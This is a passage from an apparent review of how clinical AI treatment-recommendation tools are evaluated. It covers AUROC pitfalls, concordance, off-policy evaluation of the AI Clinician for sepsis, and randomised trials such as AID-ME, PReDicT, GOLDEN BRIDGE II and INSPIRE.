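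The model ranks escitalopram first most often, and Benrimoh and colleagues say that the drug drives much of the predicted gain. They fairly point out that other research also puts escitalopram among the more effective antidepressants. But a clinic could prescribe it to everyone without any software. Neither analysis compares the model's choices with giving everyone escitalopram, and that comparison is needed to find out what personalising adds.

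The developers rightly point out that all ten treatments are standard first choices or common combinations, so a patient who follows a bad recommendation still gets a reasonable drug. A modest AUROC and an optimistic estimate may be enough to justify a trial of such a tool, but they would be weak grounds for adopting it. The team later ran a trial, called AID-ME.

### When acting on an accurate forecast does harm

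AUROC has another weakness, which shows up only after clinicians start using a model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model like the cancer one, which led clinicians to withhold radiotherapy from the patients who benefit most, can look even more accurate after it has harmed patients.

In an invented example, 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours live for six months whether or not they get radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 live that long with radiotherapy and 20 without it. At first the hospital treats everyone, and a model that ranks patients by how fast their tumours grow has an AUROC of 0.60. The hospital then adopts the model and stops treating the patients with fast-growing tumours, so 20 more of them die within six months. This widens the gap in survival between the two groups, which raises the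 AUROC to 0.71.

The reverse can happen too. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 20 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack without treatment. A model that separates the two groups has an AUROC of 0.62. Doctors use it to give a preventive drug to the high-risk group, whose heart attacks fall to 20. The model has helped prevent 20 heart attacks, but its AUROC has dropped to 0.50 because both groups now have the same heart attack rate.

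| | AUROC before use | AUROC after use | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer model, treatment withheld | 0.60 | 0.71 | 20 more deaths |
| Heart model, treatment added | 0.62 | 0.50 | 20 fewer heart attacks |

A hospital that checked only accuracy after installing these two models would keep the first and withdraw the second.

The paper reaches a similar conclusion about calibration, which is how closely a model's predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. Of the patients whom a well-calibrated model gives a 30% risk, about 30% go on to have the outcome. If a model is well calibrated on old records and stays that way once clinicians act on it, their actions can't have changed the outcomes it forecasts, so it was no use for making decisions. This is the opposite of how most people would see it, since they would count steady calibration in a model's favour.

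The proofs cover a situation simpler than real practice, with one treatment, one yes-or-no fact about the patient, and a past in which clinicians had treated either everyone or no one. But the researchers also found harmful models with a rising AUROC in simulations with treatment effects of ordinary size. The conditions for harm don't depend on the model's performance on historical data, so a high AUROC at another hospital doesn't protect against harm either.

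A model that forecasts the outcome on each drug separately, as Aifred's does, is less exposed to this problem, provided its forecasts reflect the drugs' effects and not which patients received them in the past.

### Concordance and the reward for copying

Concordance is easier to understand than AUROC but also easier to misread, because a tool that agrees with doctors more often can still lead to worse outcomes. Suppose doctors give drug A to 80 of 100 patients and drug B to the other 20. Drug A works for 40% of patients and drug B for 50%, but nobody has noticed, so 42 patients recover. A tool that always recommends A agrees with the doctors in 80% of cases, but always following it would reduce recoveries to 40. A tool that always recommends B agrees with them in 20% of cases, and always following it would raise recoveries to 50.

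Low concordance isn't a good sign in itself, because a tool that picked drugs at random would also often disagree with doctors. Concordance doesn't show whether patients would have done better on the tool's choice or the doctor's when the two differ, and the tool can change treatment only in those cases.

Weisenthal objects that a model trained to imitate doctors is optimised to match their prescribing as closely as possible, without regard to what happens to the patient afterwards. He imagines a community of doctors who prescribe statins by looking only at cholesterol levels. A model that copied them perfectly would take no account of heart attacks, or even of whether the patients' cholesterol came down.

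Concordance can also be reported as an AUROC. The Danish model that suggested therapy programmes had AUROCs of over 0.9, but these measured how well it reproduced psychologists' past choices. Aifred's antidepressant model had an AUROC of 0.65 on a much harder task, predicting whether patients would get better. A clinician who compared the two numbers would conclude that the Danish model was stronger, but could learn from them only that psychologists' choices are easier to predict than recovery from depression.

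Still, copying clinicians' decisions is sometimes a reasonable aim. If doctors' habits rest on good trials, a tool that reproduces those habits will also reflect that evidence. If specialists treat a disease better than general practitioners do, a tool that copies the specialists could help the general practitioners. If the tool is meant to save time on routine cases, it should match what the clinician would do. In each case, somebody still needs separate evidence that the clinicians being copied are good at the task.

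Weisenthal adds that departing from standard practice can be a problem in medicine, so it makes sense to give imitation some weight. He describes a compromise in which the computer looks for the rule π that maximises

expected benefit to the patient − λ × (distance from usual practice)

When λ is zero, usual practice has no effect on the tool's recommendations, and when λ is very large, the tool copies usual practice. Doctors strike this balance all the time without writing it down. For example, a doctor who advises against a statin because the patient wants to avoid side effects above all else, when most colleagues would prescribe it, has in effect set λ to zero. Nobody has a good method for choosing λ for software.

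### Off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation accounts for both the choice of treatment and the patient's outcome, whereas concordance leaves out the outcome and AUROC leaves out the choice of treatment. A policy is a rule for which treatment to give in each situation. Researchers use records of patients whom clinicians treated under their own policy to estimate how the same kind of patient would have fared under the tool's policy.

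The usual method is importance sampling. It gives each past patient a weight according to how well their actual treatment fits the tool's policy, then averages the outcomes using those weights. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the formula for the weight of patient *n*:

w_n = the product, over every decision *t*, of π_e(a_t | s_t) ÷ π_b(a_t | s_t)

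Here s_t is the patient's state at that decision, a_t is the treatment they got, π_e is the chance that the tool would have chosen it, and π_b is the chance that clinicians would have. In the weighted version of the method, the estimated value of the tool's policy is

V = Σ w_n R_n ÷ Σ w_n

where R_n is the patient's outcome, usually +100 for survival and −100 for death.

In an example with four patients, a tool always recommends a single treatment. Clinicians made three decisions for patient 1 and gave the recommended treatment each time, though they choose it only half the time in that situation. Each decision contributes 1 ÷ ½ = 2, so the patient's weight is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. With this weight, patient 1 also represents the similar patients whom clinicians treated differently. Patients 2 and 3 each get a weight of 1 because the tool recommended what clinicians always do. Patient 4 received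 a treatment the tool would not have chosen, and a single mismatch makes the weight 0.

| Patient | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Survived (+100) |
| 2 | 1 | Died (−100) |
| 3 | 1 | Died (−100) |
| 4 | 0 | Survived (+100) |

The clinicians' average is 0, since half their patients survived. The estimate for the tool is (800 − 100 − 100) ÷ 10 = 60, which corresponds to 80% survival. The tool seems far better than the clinicians only because of patient 1. If that patient had died, the estimate would have been −100.

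Statisticians express this fragility as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients who would give about as reliable an answer:

(Σ w)² ÷ Σ w² = 10² ÷ (64 + 1 + 1 + 0) ≈ 1.5

So four patients have supplied the information of one and a half.

The problem is worse with real sepsis data, because each patient's care involves many decisions. Gottesman and colleagues trained a sepsis model on a public hospital database, where the average stay was 13 four-hour steps. If clinicians had a 50% chance of agreeing with a tool at each step, only one such stay in 8,192 would match throughout. In their test set of 3,855 patients, an average of just 25 had a weight above zero. The researchers call this the effective sample size, but it is a generous count because it treats all 25 equally, whatever their weights. Those 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps.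 Even a policy of always doing what clinicians most often do in each state matched only 167 patients.

The weighted formula divides by the sum of the weights, which keeps the result between −100 and 100. The basic formula divides by the number of patients, and on these data it produced values many orders of magnitude outside that range. The weighted formula's results vary less but are biased, and Gottesman and colleagues warn that the basic formula's extreme results are a reason to distrust both.

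They also tested the method on policies that nobody would defend. One of these gave no fluids or vasopressors to anyone, yet it scored higher than both the clinicians and the trained model under one common version of weighted importance sampling. The only patients who match such a policy are those whose doctors saw no need for either treatment. Most of these patients survive, and the estimate attributes their survival to the policy.

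As in other studies of past records, the method goes wrong if the records omit a confounder, because π_b and the weights will then be wrong. Simplifying complete records can cause the same problem, since reducing a patient's whole history to one of a few hundred states discards most of it.

The estimate applies to patients whose clinicians follow the tool at every step, but the intensive-care clinicians who tried such a tool mostly followed only part of its advice or none of it. The estimate therefore leaves open how patients would fare when clinicians use the tool in practice.

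### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician is the best-known treatment tool whose validation depends on off-policy evaluation. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained it on intensive-care records from a teaching hospital in the United States. The model gained 100 points when a patient survived for 90 days and lost 100 when a patient died. It groups similar patients into 750 states, and because the computer can group them in different ways, the researchers built 500 versions and kept the one with the best worst-case estimate. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals, using survival to hospital discharge because 90-day survival was missing.

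On those admissions, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the model's policy and 56.9 for the clinicians'. Under the model's policy, patients would have received less fluid and more vasopressor, spending 30% of the time on vasopressors instead of the actual 17%. Testing on a separate set of hospitals was a strength, and many models are never tested this way. But the researchers acknowledge that some laboratory results available to the model would have come back too late for the clinicians to use.

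When Sivaraman and colleagues rebuilt the model for their interviews, they used 18,143 patients from a newer version of the same teaching hospital's database. Their estimated policy value was 83.8, within the 80 to 90 that the original team had found there. This shows that the calculation can be repeated, but not that the answer is right, because the same method applied to the same hospital would repeat the same bias.

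An average reward of 83.8 implies that about 8% of patients die, because the average is 100 − 200m when a fraction m of patients die. Models like this usually count later rewards for slightly less, which would make the implied death rate lower still. In the original data from that hospital, 18.9% of patients died within 90 days. Taken literally, the model would more than halve deaths from sepsis by adjusting two treatments that doctors already use. The estimate needs closer scrutiny because the improvement is so large and, according to the original paper, attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to find new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had all failed.

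Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) examined the tool more closely in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) answered them point by point in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

The critics' most serious point came from a chart in the original paper, which showed that in most of the 500 versions, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians. Jeter and colleagues wrote that this "does not pass the smell test". They argued that the method also inflates the model's score, because when a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the clinicians but drops out of the model's score if the model would have recommended anything different.

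Komorowski and colleagues replied that the no-drug policy's score comes only from the healthiest patients, the same explanation Gottesman and colleagues had given. They denied that this effect inflates the model's score, because the model recommends more vasopressor than doctors give, whereas a model that had merely learned from healthy patients would recommend none. This shows that the model differs from the no-drug policy, but not that the patients whose treatment matched its advice were typical. The 25 matching patients in Gottesman's test were not typical, and three of the AI Clinician's creators co-authored that paper.

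Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the model and showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while the model advised no treatment. The reply to this criticism is stronger. Their version used different time steps and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors, so it never had to learn when to withhold them. A single odd case also proves little, particularly since the patient's own clinicians had left the low blood pressure largely untreated for more than ten hours.

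The critics seem to have the stronger argument about time steps. Vasopressors act so quickly that, within a four-hour step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can start a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The summary of that step might then show normal blood pressure and a vasopressor, and a model could learn to recommend vasopressors for patients who don't need them. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours was coarse and called it a first compromise between detail and the data available. Researchers were still studying the question in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025).

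The two sides also disagreed about what the model should aim for. Jeter and colleagues wanted it to earn some reward for keeping blood pressure up. The AI Clinician's designers replied that trials had found no difference in deaths between blood pressure targets, and that treatments which improve such numbers in the short term have sometimes made survival worse. The designers' position is closer to what clinicians ask for, since blood pressure matters to patients only as a means to survival.

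As further evidence, the original paper reported that patients whose actual doses were close to the model's recommendations had the lowest death rate, and that the rate rose as doses moved further away in either direction. On a chart, this makes a U shape with the model's advice at the bottom. Gottesman and colleagues got the same U shape from their own sepsis model, from a policy of picking doses at random, and from a policy of never treating anyone. For vasopressors, the three charts were indistinguishable.

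This happens because of how the model's dose levels are set. They divide past doses into equal-sized groups, and most past doses were small, so every level except the top one is close to zero on the chart's scale. For most patients, the difference between the actual and recommended doses is therefore roughly the actual dose. Sicker patients get bigger doses and die more often, which produces the rising arm of the U whatever the model recommends.

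In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that had been tested only on past records, was "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device, and first needed testing on new patients. That is a fair account of what they had shown, but it is much more modest than "learns optimal treatment strategies" in the title of the original paper, which is what most doctors would have seen.

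### What tests on past records are good for

The best argument for testing on past records is that the alternative is trying an unproven policy on people with a life-threatening illness. Re-running a model on old records costs little and harms no patients, while a trial such as ARISE FLUIDS needs a thousand patients. Gottesman and colleagues, after listing what can go wrong, still call hospital databases "a gold mine" and say it would be unethical to leave them unused.

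Tests on past records are especially useful for exposing bad models before any patient is at risk. Gottesman and colleagues found that their sepsis models tended to recommend almost no treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the models had learned that something doctors rarely tried might work better. Any intensive-care doctor would spot this error on reading the recommendations. In another check, the researchers sorted patients into 100 states, trained a model, and repeated the process with different random starts. The new models recommended the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time. A tool whose advice depends that heavily on the random start isn't ready for a trial.

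However, the screening works only if the test suits the tool. Under the minimum AUROC of 0.65 that Aifred's team set, the model that used only severity would have passed, and the one that could predict which drug suits which patient would have failed.

Old randomised trials are a much better screen for a single decision, such as the choice of a first antidepressant, as Weisenthal's version of the weighting formula shows. In a trial that assigns two drugs by coin toss, the chance π_b of getting either drug is exactly one half for every patient, whatever the doctor noticed. Patients who got the recommended drug have a weight of 2 and the others have a weight of 0, so about half the patients count equally, and a trial of 600 has an effective sample of about 300. The same formula reduces a sepsis database to a couple of dozen patients, but it works well here because there is one decision instead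 of thirteen and no need to estimate how doctors made it.

For sepsis, Gottesman and colleagues advise developers to keep a tool's recommendations close to what clinicians already do, so that enough past patients received the recommended treatments to evaluate it. They also suggest that tools offer several acceptable treatments, so that more patients match, and ask developers to report how the weights are distributed across patients. Komorowski and colleagues had already ruled out treatments that clinicians hardly ever chose. In 513 of the 750 states, the AI Clinician's recommendation was one that clinicians had followed more than 5% of the time. Excluding rare treatments is a sensible safety rule, but 5% is still low for evaluation, because a patient who gets a treatment that one clinician in twenty would choose is counted as 20 patients, and as 400 after two such decisions in a row.

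Staying close to current practice also limits how much a tool can improve on it. Gottesman and colleagues accept this and say nobody should expect to find in old records a wonderful treatment that no doctor ever tried. They hope instead for tools that help doctors "mimic the best doctors at their best moments".

Past records can also suggest what to test next. The AI Clinician's main departure from practice was to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor, and the analysis of past records could not establish whether that saves lives. The ARISE FLUIDS trial randomly assigns patients to much the same alternatives. It will not show whether the model correctly identifies which patients need less fluid, but it can show whether the model's general recommendation is safe.

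## Randomised trials that measure whether patients get better

A few developers have tested their tools in outcome trials as well as on past records. One is the company behind the Aifred antidepressant tool, whose model had an AUROC of 0.65 on past patients. In *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*, Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues (2025) report a trial much like the one the primary care clinicians had asked for. Some clinicians treated depression with the tool and others without it, and the investigators counted how many patients in each group recovered.

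### The AID-ME trial

AID-ME is a cluster trial. The investigators randomised clinicians, and each clinician's patients formed one cluster in that clinician's group. If they had randomised patients individually, a doctor who had seen the tool's advice for one patient might have remembered it when treating another in the comparison group. Of the 47 clinicians, at nine sites in Canada and the United States, 25 had the tool and 22 did not.

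Two parts of the tool give advice. A rule-based guide follows the Canadian depression guidelines. For example, if symptoms have not fallen by a quarter after four weeks, it reminds the clinician that the guidelines suggest switching drugs or adding another. The machine-learned part shows the model's forecasts for its ten treatments in ranked order. It informs only the first choice of treatment, because the model can't revise its forecasts after a drug has failed.

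The comparison group got more than usual care. Its clinicians had the same guideline training and saw their patients' symptom questionnaires, and its patients used the same app. The trial therefore tested what the guide and the forecasts add for clinicians who already have good information. Patients did not know how the two groups differed, and the raters who scored their symptoms did not know which group each patient was in.

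The main outcome was remission, defined as a score below 11 on a 60-point depression scale at the end of a patient's time in the trial, normally 12 weeks. All patients started at 20 or more. In the table, p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect.

| | With the tool (42 patients) | Without it (19 patients) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remission | 12 (28.6%) | 0 | 0.01 |
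| Symptom score at least halved | 17 (40.5%) | 3 (15.8%) | 0.06 |
| Average fall in score | 12.0 points | 4.9 points | 0.05 |
| Average fall per week | 1.26 points | 0.37 points | 0.03 |

In the earlier analysis of past trial patients, remission was 12 percentage points higher among those who happened to get the model's choice. In AID-ME it was almost 29 points higher, but that larger difference probably has more to do with the small comparison group of 19 patients than with the model.

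### Why the result is preliminary

The investigators stopped the trial early when the money ran out, after delays during the pandemic. They had planned for 325 patients and analysed 61. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Artificial Intelligence in Depression* (Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues, 2024), the plan assumed that 35% of patients would reach remission without the tool and aimed for a 90% chance of detecting a rise to 55%. The remission rate among patients whose clinicians had the tool was lower than the 35% expected without it.

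The kind of patient enrolled explains much of this. All came from psychiatric clinics, and most had had depression before. Benrimoh and colleagues cite a similar group of outpatients, of whom only 11% reached remission, and argue that the true rate in their comparison group was probably about 10%. The gap between the groups would then be roughly 20 percentage points, the size they had planned for.

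The argument is reasonable, but it undermines the p-value. Ten per cent of the 19 comparison patients is about two, and if two had recovered, the same test would have given a p-value of about 0.19, which is not statistically significant. With one recovery, it would have been just under 0.05. A simple calculation from the actual results puts the true gap between about 8 and 44 percentage points, and that range is too narrow because it ignores the fact that patients of the same clinician tend to be alike.

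Clinicians with the tool also recruited more patients, 53 against 21. All the clinicians knew which group they were in before they invited anyone, so those with the tool may have picked patients it seemed likely to help, or tried harder to recruit. Randomising clinicians doesn't prevent this. Dropout is a smaller worry. Eleven of the 53 patients and two of the 21 left before a second symptom rating, but counting all of them as not recovered still gives recovery rates of 23% with the tool and zero without it.

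It is also unclear how much the machine-learned part contributed. About two-thirds of the clinicians opened its forecasts at the first visit and almost none did later, as the design intended. Between half and four-fifths used the rule-based guide at each visit. The investigators had also told the clinicians to expect escitalopram, the model's usual first choice. A third group given only the guide could have separated the effects of the two parts.

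None of the clinicians worked in primary care, although the investigators had tried to recruit there. Many of the investigators, including the first author, were employees or shareholders of Aifred Health, which helped to fund the trial. In the 2024 version, the investigators said they had demonstrated "clinical effectiveness and safety". In the journal version, they more accurately call the same results "preliminary evidence" and ask independent investigators to repeat the work in more patients.

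### PReDicT, a larger antidepressant trial

PReDicT had 15 times as many patients and a less promising result. *The clinical effectiveness of using a predictive algorithm to guide antidepressant treatment* (Browning, Bilderbeck and colleagues, 2021) tested a machine-learning tool that helps decide whether to change a drug, not which drug to start.

The tool relies on an early effect of antidepressants. Depressed people tend to read ambiguous faces as less happy than other people do, and the drugs begin to change this within days, well before most patients feel better. Patients looked at faces for half a second each and named the emotion, once before starting their drug and again a week later. A classifier combined the change in their answers with the change in their symptoms and predicted whether they were responding. If it predicted they were not, the clinician received advice to raise the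 dose, switch drug or add another, and the patient repeated the test a week later. In development, the classifier's predictions had been right 60% of the time.

Browning and colleagues randomised 913 individual patients in five European countries, about three-quarters of them from primary care, to treatment guided by the test or to usual care. The main outcome was response, defined as a symptom score that fell by at least half after eight weeks. The response rate was 55.9% in the guided group and 51.8% in the usual-care group. The odds ratio was 1.18, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.89 to 1.56. This interval corresponds to a response rate between about 3 percentage points lower and about 11 points higher with guided treatment.

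The four-point advantage came from the patients' own questionnaires. When clinicians or researchers scored the symptoms, 57.6% of the guided group and 58.4% of the usual-care group had responded. Remission rates on the patients' questionnaires were practically the same. The guided group had less anxiety at eight weeks and functioned better at 24 weeks, and the investigators conclude that personalised treatment may improve outcomes. That conclusion is generous, because patients could work out which group they were in, and one or two of many secondary measures can easily differ by chance.

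Clinicians did act on the advice. Within two weeks, 65% of the patients whom the test flagged as not responding had their medication changed, compared with 20% of flagged patients in usual care, where clinicians never saw the test results. Clinicians ignoring the test therefore can't be the main reason for the null result. Either the predictions were wrong too often, or changing drugs a few weeks sooner doesn't help much.

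### Stroke and blood clots

The strongest evidence that a tool with a learned component can improve patients' health comes from stroke care. *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports GOLDEN BRIDGE II, a trial of 77 Chinese hospitals, with 38 randomised to a decision-support system and 39 to usual care. The hospitals enrolled 21,603 patients within a week of a stroke caused by a blocked artery.

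*Rationale and design of the GOLDEN BRIDGE II* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes AI software that analysed patients' scans and helped classify the cause of their stroke. The treatment advice came mainly from written guidelines.

The main outcome was a new stroke, a heart attack or death from vascular disease within three months. It happened to 2.9% of patients in the hospitals with the system and 3.9% in the others, a hazard ratio of 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93). That is one fewer event for about every 95 patients. The difference lasted for a year (4.0% against 5.5%), and bleeding was no more common with the system. Disability and deaths from all causes did not differ significantly.

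One physician who rated the paper for a McMaster University service called this pattern "slightly anomalous", since preventing strokes ought to prevent disability. It may not be so strange, because most disability at three months comes from the stroke that brought the patient to hospital, and one fewer event per hundred patients would barely change the average.

How the system worked is less clear. The hospitals using it delivered 91.4% of the recommended items of care, compared with 89.8% in the others, a difference that looks small beside a 26% fall in vascular events. The system may have improved care in ways this measure missed. The BMJ Group's *Offers a more efficient and scalable method for improving stroke care* reports the investigators' caution that differences between hospitals, including outpatient care afterwards, could have affected the findings. Because the trial randomised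 only 77 hospitals, such differences may not have evened out between the groups, however many patients each hospital treated. To check this, the investigators compared hospitals instead of patients, and those using the system still had better results.

*Integrating artificial intelligence into venous thromboembolism care* (2026), a review, describes a blood-clot trial with a similar puzzle. Software extracted facts from the records of 19,785 inpatients, recalculated established risk scores every six hours, and texted clinicians about patients at high risk. Clots acquired in hospital fell by 46%, or 0.23 percentage points, apparently from about 0.5% to 0.27%. Yet the share of patients who received preventive treatment didn't rise, although the use of mechanical methods and the intensity of drug treatment did. As in the stroke trial, the tool relied heavily on conventional clinical rules.

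### Antibiotics, a trial that clinicians' behaviour decided

The INSPIRE trials show how quickly a tool can change prescribing, though their main outcome was not patients' health. Doctors often give patients admitted with pneumonia extended-spectrum antibiotics, which work on resistant bacteria, even though few of these patients have such bacteria. Gohil, Septimus and colleagues (2024), in *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia*, randomised 59 US community hospitals to the usual efforts to limit antibiotics, either alone or with a prompt on the ordering screen and extra training and feedback.

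The prompt appeared only when a doctor ordered one of these drugs for a patient whose estimated risk of a resistant infection was below 10%. Investigators had derived the risk estimates from the records of 199,903 patients, using a method that repeatedly splits patients into higher- and lower-risk groups. The doctor could replace the order with a standard antibiotic in one click or ignore the prompt.

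In the first three days of the stay, the prompts cut the use of extended-spectrum drugs by 28% (rate ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.78). The time before transfer to intensive care and the length of stay did not differ significantly, so patients were probably no worse off. They should benefit later if fewer develop resistant infections, but the main result measures antibiotic use rather than patients' health.

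The same team ran a parallel trial in 59 hospitals, reported in Gohil, Septimus and Kleinman's *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection* (2024). Two more trials, on abdominal and skin infections, also significantly reduced the use of extended-spectrum antibiotics, according to the NIH Collaboratory's *In INSPIRE Trials, Automated Prompts Reduced Unnecessary Prescribing of Extended-Spectrum Antibiotics* (2025). CIDRAP's *Benefits from computerized antibiotic stewardship prompt continue through hospital stay, study finds* reports that, in a later analysis of all four trials, the reduction lasted beyond the first days of the hospital stay.

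### Sepsis and chatbots

The best-known treatment-recommendation model, the AI Clinician, is for sepsis, where there is very little trial evidence. Nobody had evaluated it prospectively when Sivaraman and colleagues wrote in 2023. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists an Imperial College London study of a reinforcement-learning tool for the same two treatments, but the study is observational and has a planned enrolment of about 15 patients, so it can do little more than help refine the tool.

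More recent sepsis research still relies on past records. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* describes OVISS, a study that used reinforcement learning to work out when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor. Starting it earlier was associated with 19% lower odds of dying in hospital. Dr Natalie Achamallah, an intensive-care specialist, says in the article that OVISS "does not tell us that reinforcement learning is better" than clinicians at such decisions. The findings support a treatment that was already in the guidelines.

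One randomised trial tested an AI tool for sepsis care that checks treatment against a quality standard rather than picking doses. According to Clinical Trials Arena, the investigators randomised physicians, who treated 301 patients. Care met SEP-1, the US quality measure for early sepsis treatment, in 82.9% of cases with the tool and 70.1% without it. Admissions to intensive care and deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. The trial was far too small to provide much evidence about deaths. If 13% of patients die in usual care, detecting a fall to 10% would take nearly 1,800 patients in each group, and this trial had about 150.

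Thousands of studies have examined large language models, but only 0.4% of those in the *Nature Medicine* review were prospective randomised trials. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Shows No Benefit Over Standard Care* (Pkhakadze, 2026) reports on a study in Kenyan primary care that measured whether patients got better. Giving clinicians decision support from ChatGPT-4o did not significantly reduce treatment failure within 14 days. "No benefit" in the title slightly overstates this result, because a trial can miss a small but real benefit.

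### How ignored advice shrinks a trial's result

Investigators estimate how many patients a trial needs from the size of the difference they hope to detect. For outcomes that either happen or don't, the usual formula for each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is really there. Suppose 30% of patients reach remission in usual care and 40% would do so if clinicians always followed the tool. The need is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 353 patients per group.

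If only half the recommendations change what the clinician does, remission rises to 35% instead of 40%. Halving the difference between the trial's two groups means it needs almost four times as many patients, because the required sample size is roughly inversely proportional to the square of that difference.

| Share of recommendations that change care | Remission with the tool | Patients needed per group |
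|---|---|---|
| All | 40% | 353 |
| Three-quarters | 37.5% | 619 |
| Half | 35% | 1,372 |
| A quarter | 32.5% | 5,386 |

The hypothetical antidepressant tool in the example of re-analysing old trials had a real benefit of only 1.5 percentage points. A trial would need about 17,400 patients per group to detect that, and even GOLDEN BRIDGE II had only about 11,000 per group.

The PReDicT trial was designed to detect a ten-point difference, which its investigators estimated would take 388 patients per group, and it had that many. If the four-point difference it found was real, confirming it would take about 2,300 per group.

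Cluster randomisation raises the required sample size further, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes and each additional one adds less information. The sample size is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of patients per cluster and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. The AID-ME team assumed seven patients per clinician and a ρ of 0.05, which gives a multiplier of 1.3 and raised the requirement from about 250 patients to 325. The same multiplier would raise the 1,372 in the table to about 1,780. The multiplier can be much larger when the clusters are hospitals. GOLDEN BRIDGE II averaged about 280 patients per hospital, so a ρ of only 0.01 would give 3.8.

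Sivaraman and colleagues cite an estimate, based on past records, that models like the AI Clinician could cut sepsis deaths from about 13% to about 5%. If that were true and clinicians followed the model, a trial with fewer than 200 patients per group, well under half the size of ARISE FLUIDS, would be enough to show the benefit. If clinicians acted on half of the advice, the trial would need about 960 per group. Either trial is feasible. Because a benefit that large would be hard to miss, a small trial that didn't find it would be good evidence against the claim.

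### Clinicians want a trial first, and a trial needs clinicians

Clinicians say they won't rely on a tool until a trial shows that it helps patients, but a trial can't show this if its clinicians don't act on the tool's advice. Seven of the 24 intensive-care clinicians who tried the sepsis model changed nothing in response to it. A trial with only clinicians like these would find no benefit even if the model's advice were perfect, and that result would reinforce their doubts.

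Clinicians can take part in a trial before they trust a tool, because taking part requires only some willingness to try it. In the vignette experiments, clinicians often followed advice that came with no evidence. In PReDicT, most patients flagged by a classifier with 60% accuracy had their medication changed, although their clinicians had no earlier trial to rely on. But clinicians who join trials are volunteers, and half of those in the AID-ME comparison group recruited no patients. Colleagues who don't volunteer may use the tool less, so the benefit in ordinary practice could be smaller than in the trial.

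A tool's design can make clinicians more likely to use it. The INSPIRE prompt appeared at the moment of ordering and took one click to accept, whereas AID-ME clinicians had to log in to a separate site. The share who logged in fell from 88% at the first visit to 56% at the last, despite reminders. Investigators could tell clinicians to follow every recommendation, but the trial would then measure an effect that hospitals could not expect in practice.

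A trial should also record what clinicians do with each piece of advice. Arts, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2017) set out to do this in *Effectiveness and usage of a decision support system to improve stroke prevention*, which studied a rule-based tool for patients with an irregular heartbeat in Dutch general practices. The software logged its use and the doctors' responses, and the team also wanted to learn why doctors departed from the guideline. Without such a log, nobody can tell whether a tool gave bad advice or gave good advice that nobody read. A developer would respond very differently to these two problems, though a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool might not care which one it had.

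A trial can also randomise only the patients for whom the tool and the clinician disagree. The clinician writes down a choice before seeing the advice. If the two match, the patient leaves the comparison, since the tool can't change the treatment. Suppose that half of the recommendations match and that the full ten-point gap appears among the rest. The trial then needs 353 patients per group. Finding them means assessing about 1,400 people, about half the 2,744 that a conventional trial would have to enrol. This design removes the dilution caused by agreement, but not the dilution caused by clinicians who reject the advice. It also doesn't measure any benefit from reassuring a clinician who had chosen well but was unsure.

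### Trials and models that keep changing

Hussain and colleagues, who ran the myeloma experiment, doubted that trials could keep up with the number of new models, and trial timelines support that doubt. GOLDEN BRIDGE II enrolled its first patient in January 2021 and was published in March 2026. PReDicT began recruiting in 2016, and its economic evaluation, *The cost-effectiveness of predictive algorithm guided primary antidepressant treatment*, came out in 2026. ChatGPT-4o was no longer OpenAI's newest model when the Kenyan result became public. Critics can reasonably question how far the results of a trial of a retired model apply to its successor.

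Randomised trials don't have to be slow. INSPIRE's pneumonia trial covered 44,780 patients in 15 months, after a baseline period and a phase-in, whereas AID-ME recruited for 17 months and analysed 61. INSPIRE ran inside one hospital company, took its outcomes from routine hospital records, and was allowed to enrol patients without individual consent. An antidepressant trial can't copy all of this, because clinics don't routinely record symptom scores at eight weeks, but a sepsis trial could use the deaths that hospitals already record.

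A protocol can also allow for updates. The PReDicT team retrained its classifier during the trial, on the first 67 usual-care patients with results, because the original had learned only from British patients taking one drug. They analysed the patients recruited after the update separately as a check on the main result. Investigators who plan such changes in advance can report which version each patient's clinician used. The GOLDEN BRIDGE II researchers expect that their system may need constant updating, according to NeuroNews' *AI-based decision support system helps improve post-stroke vascular outcomes at three months*, and the guidelines will change as well as the software.

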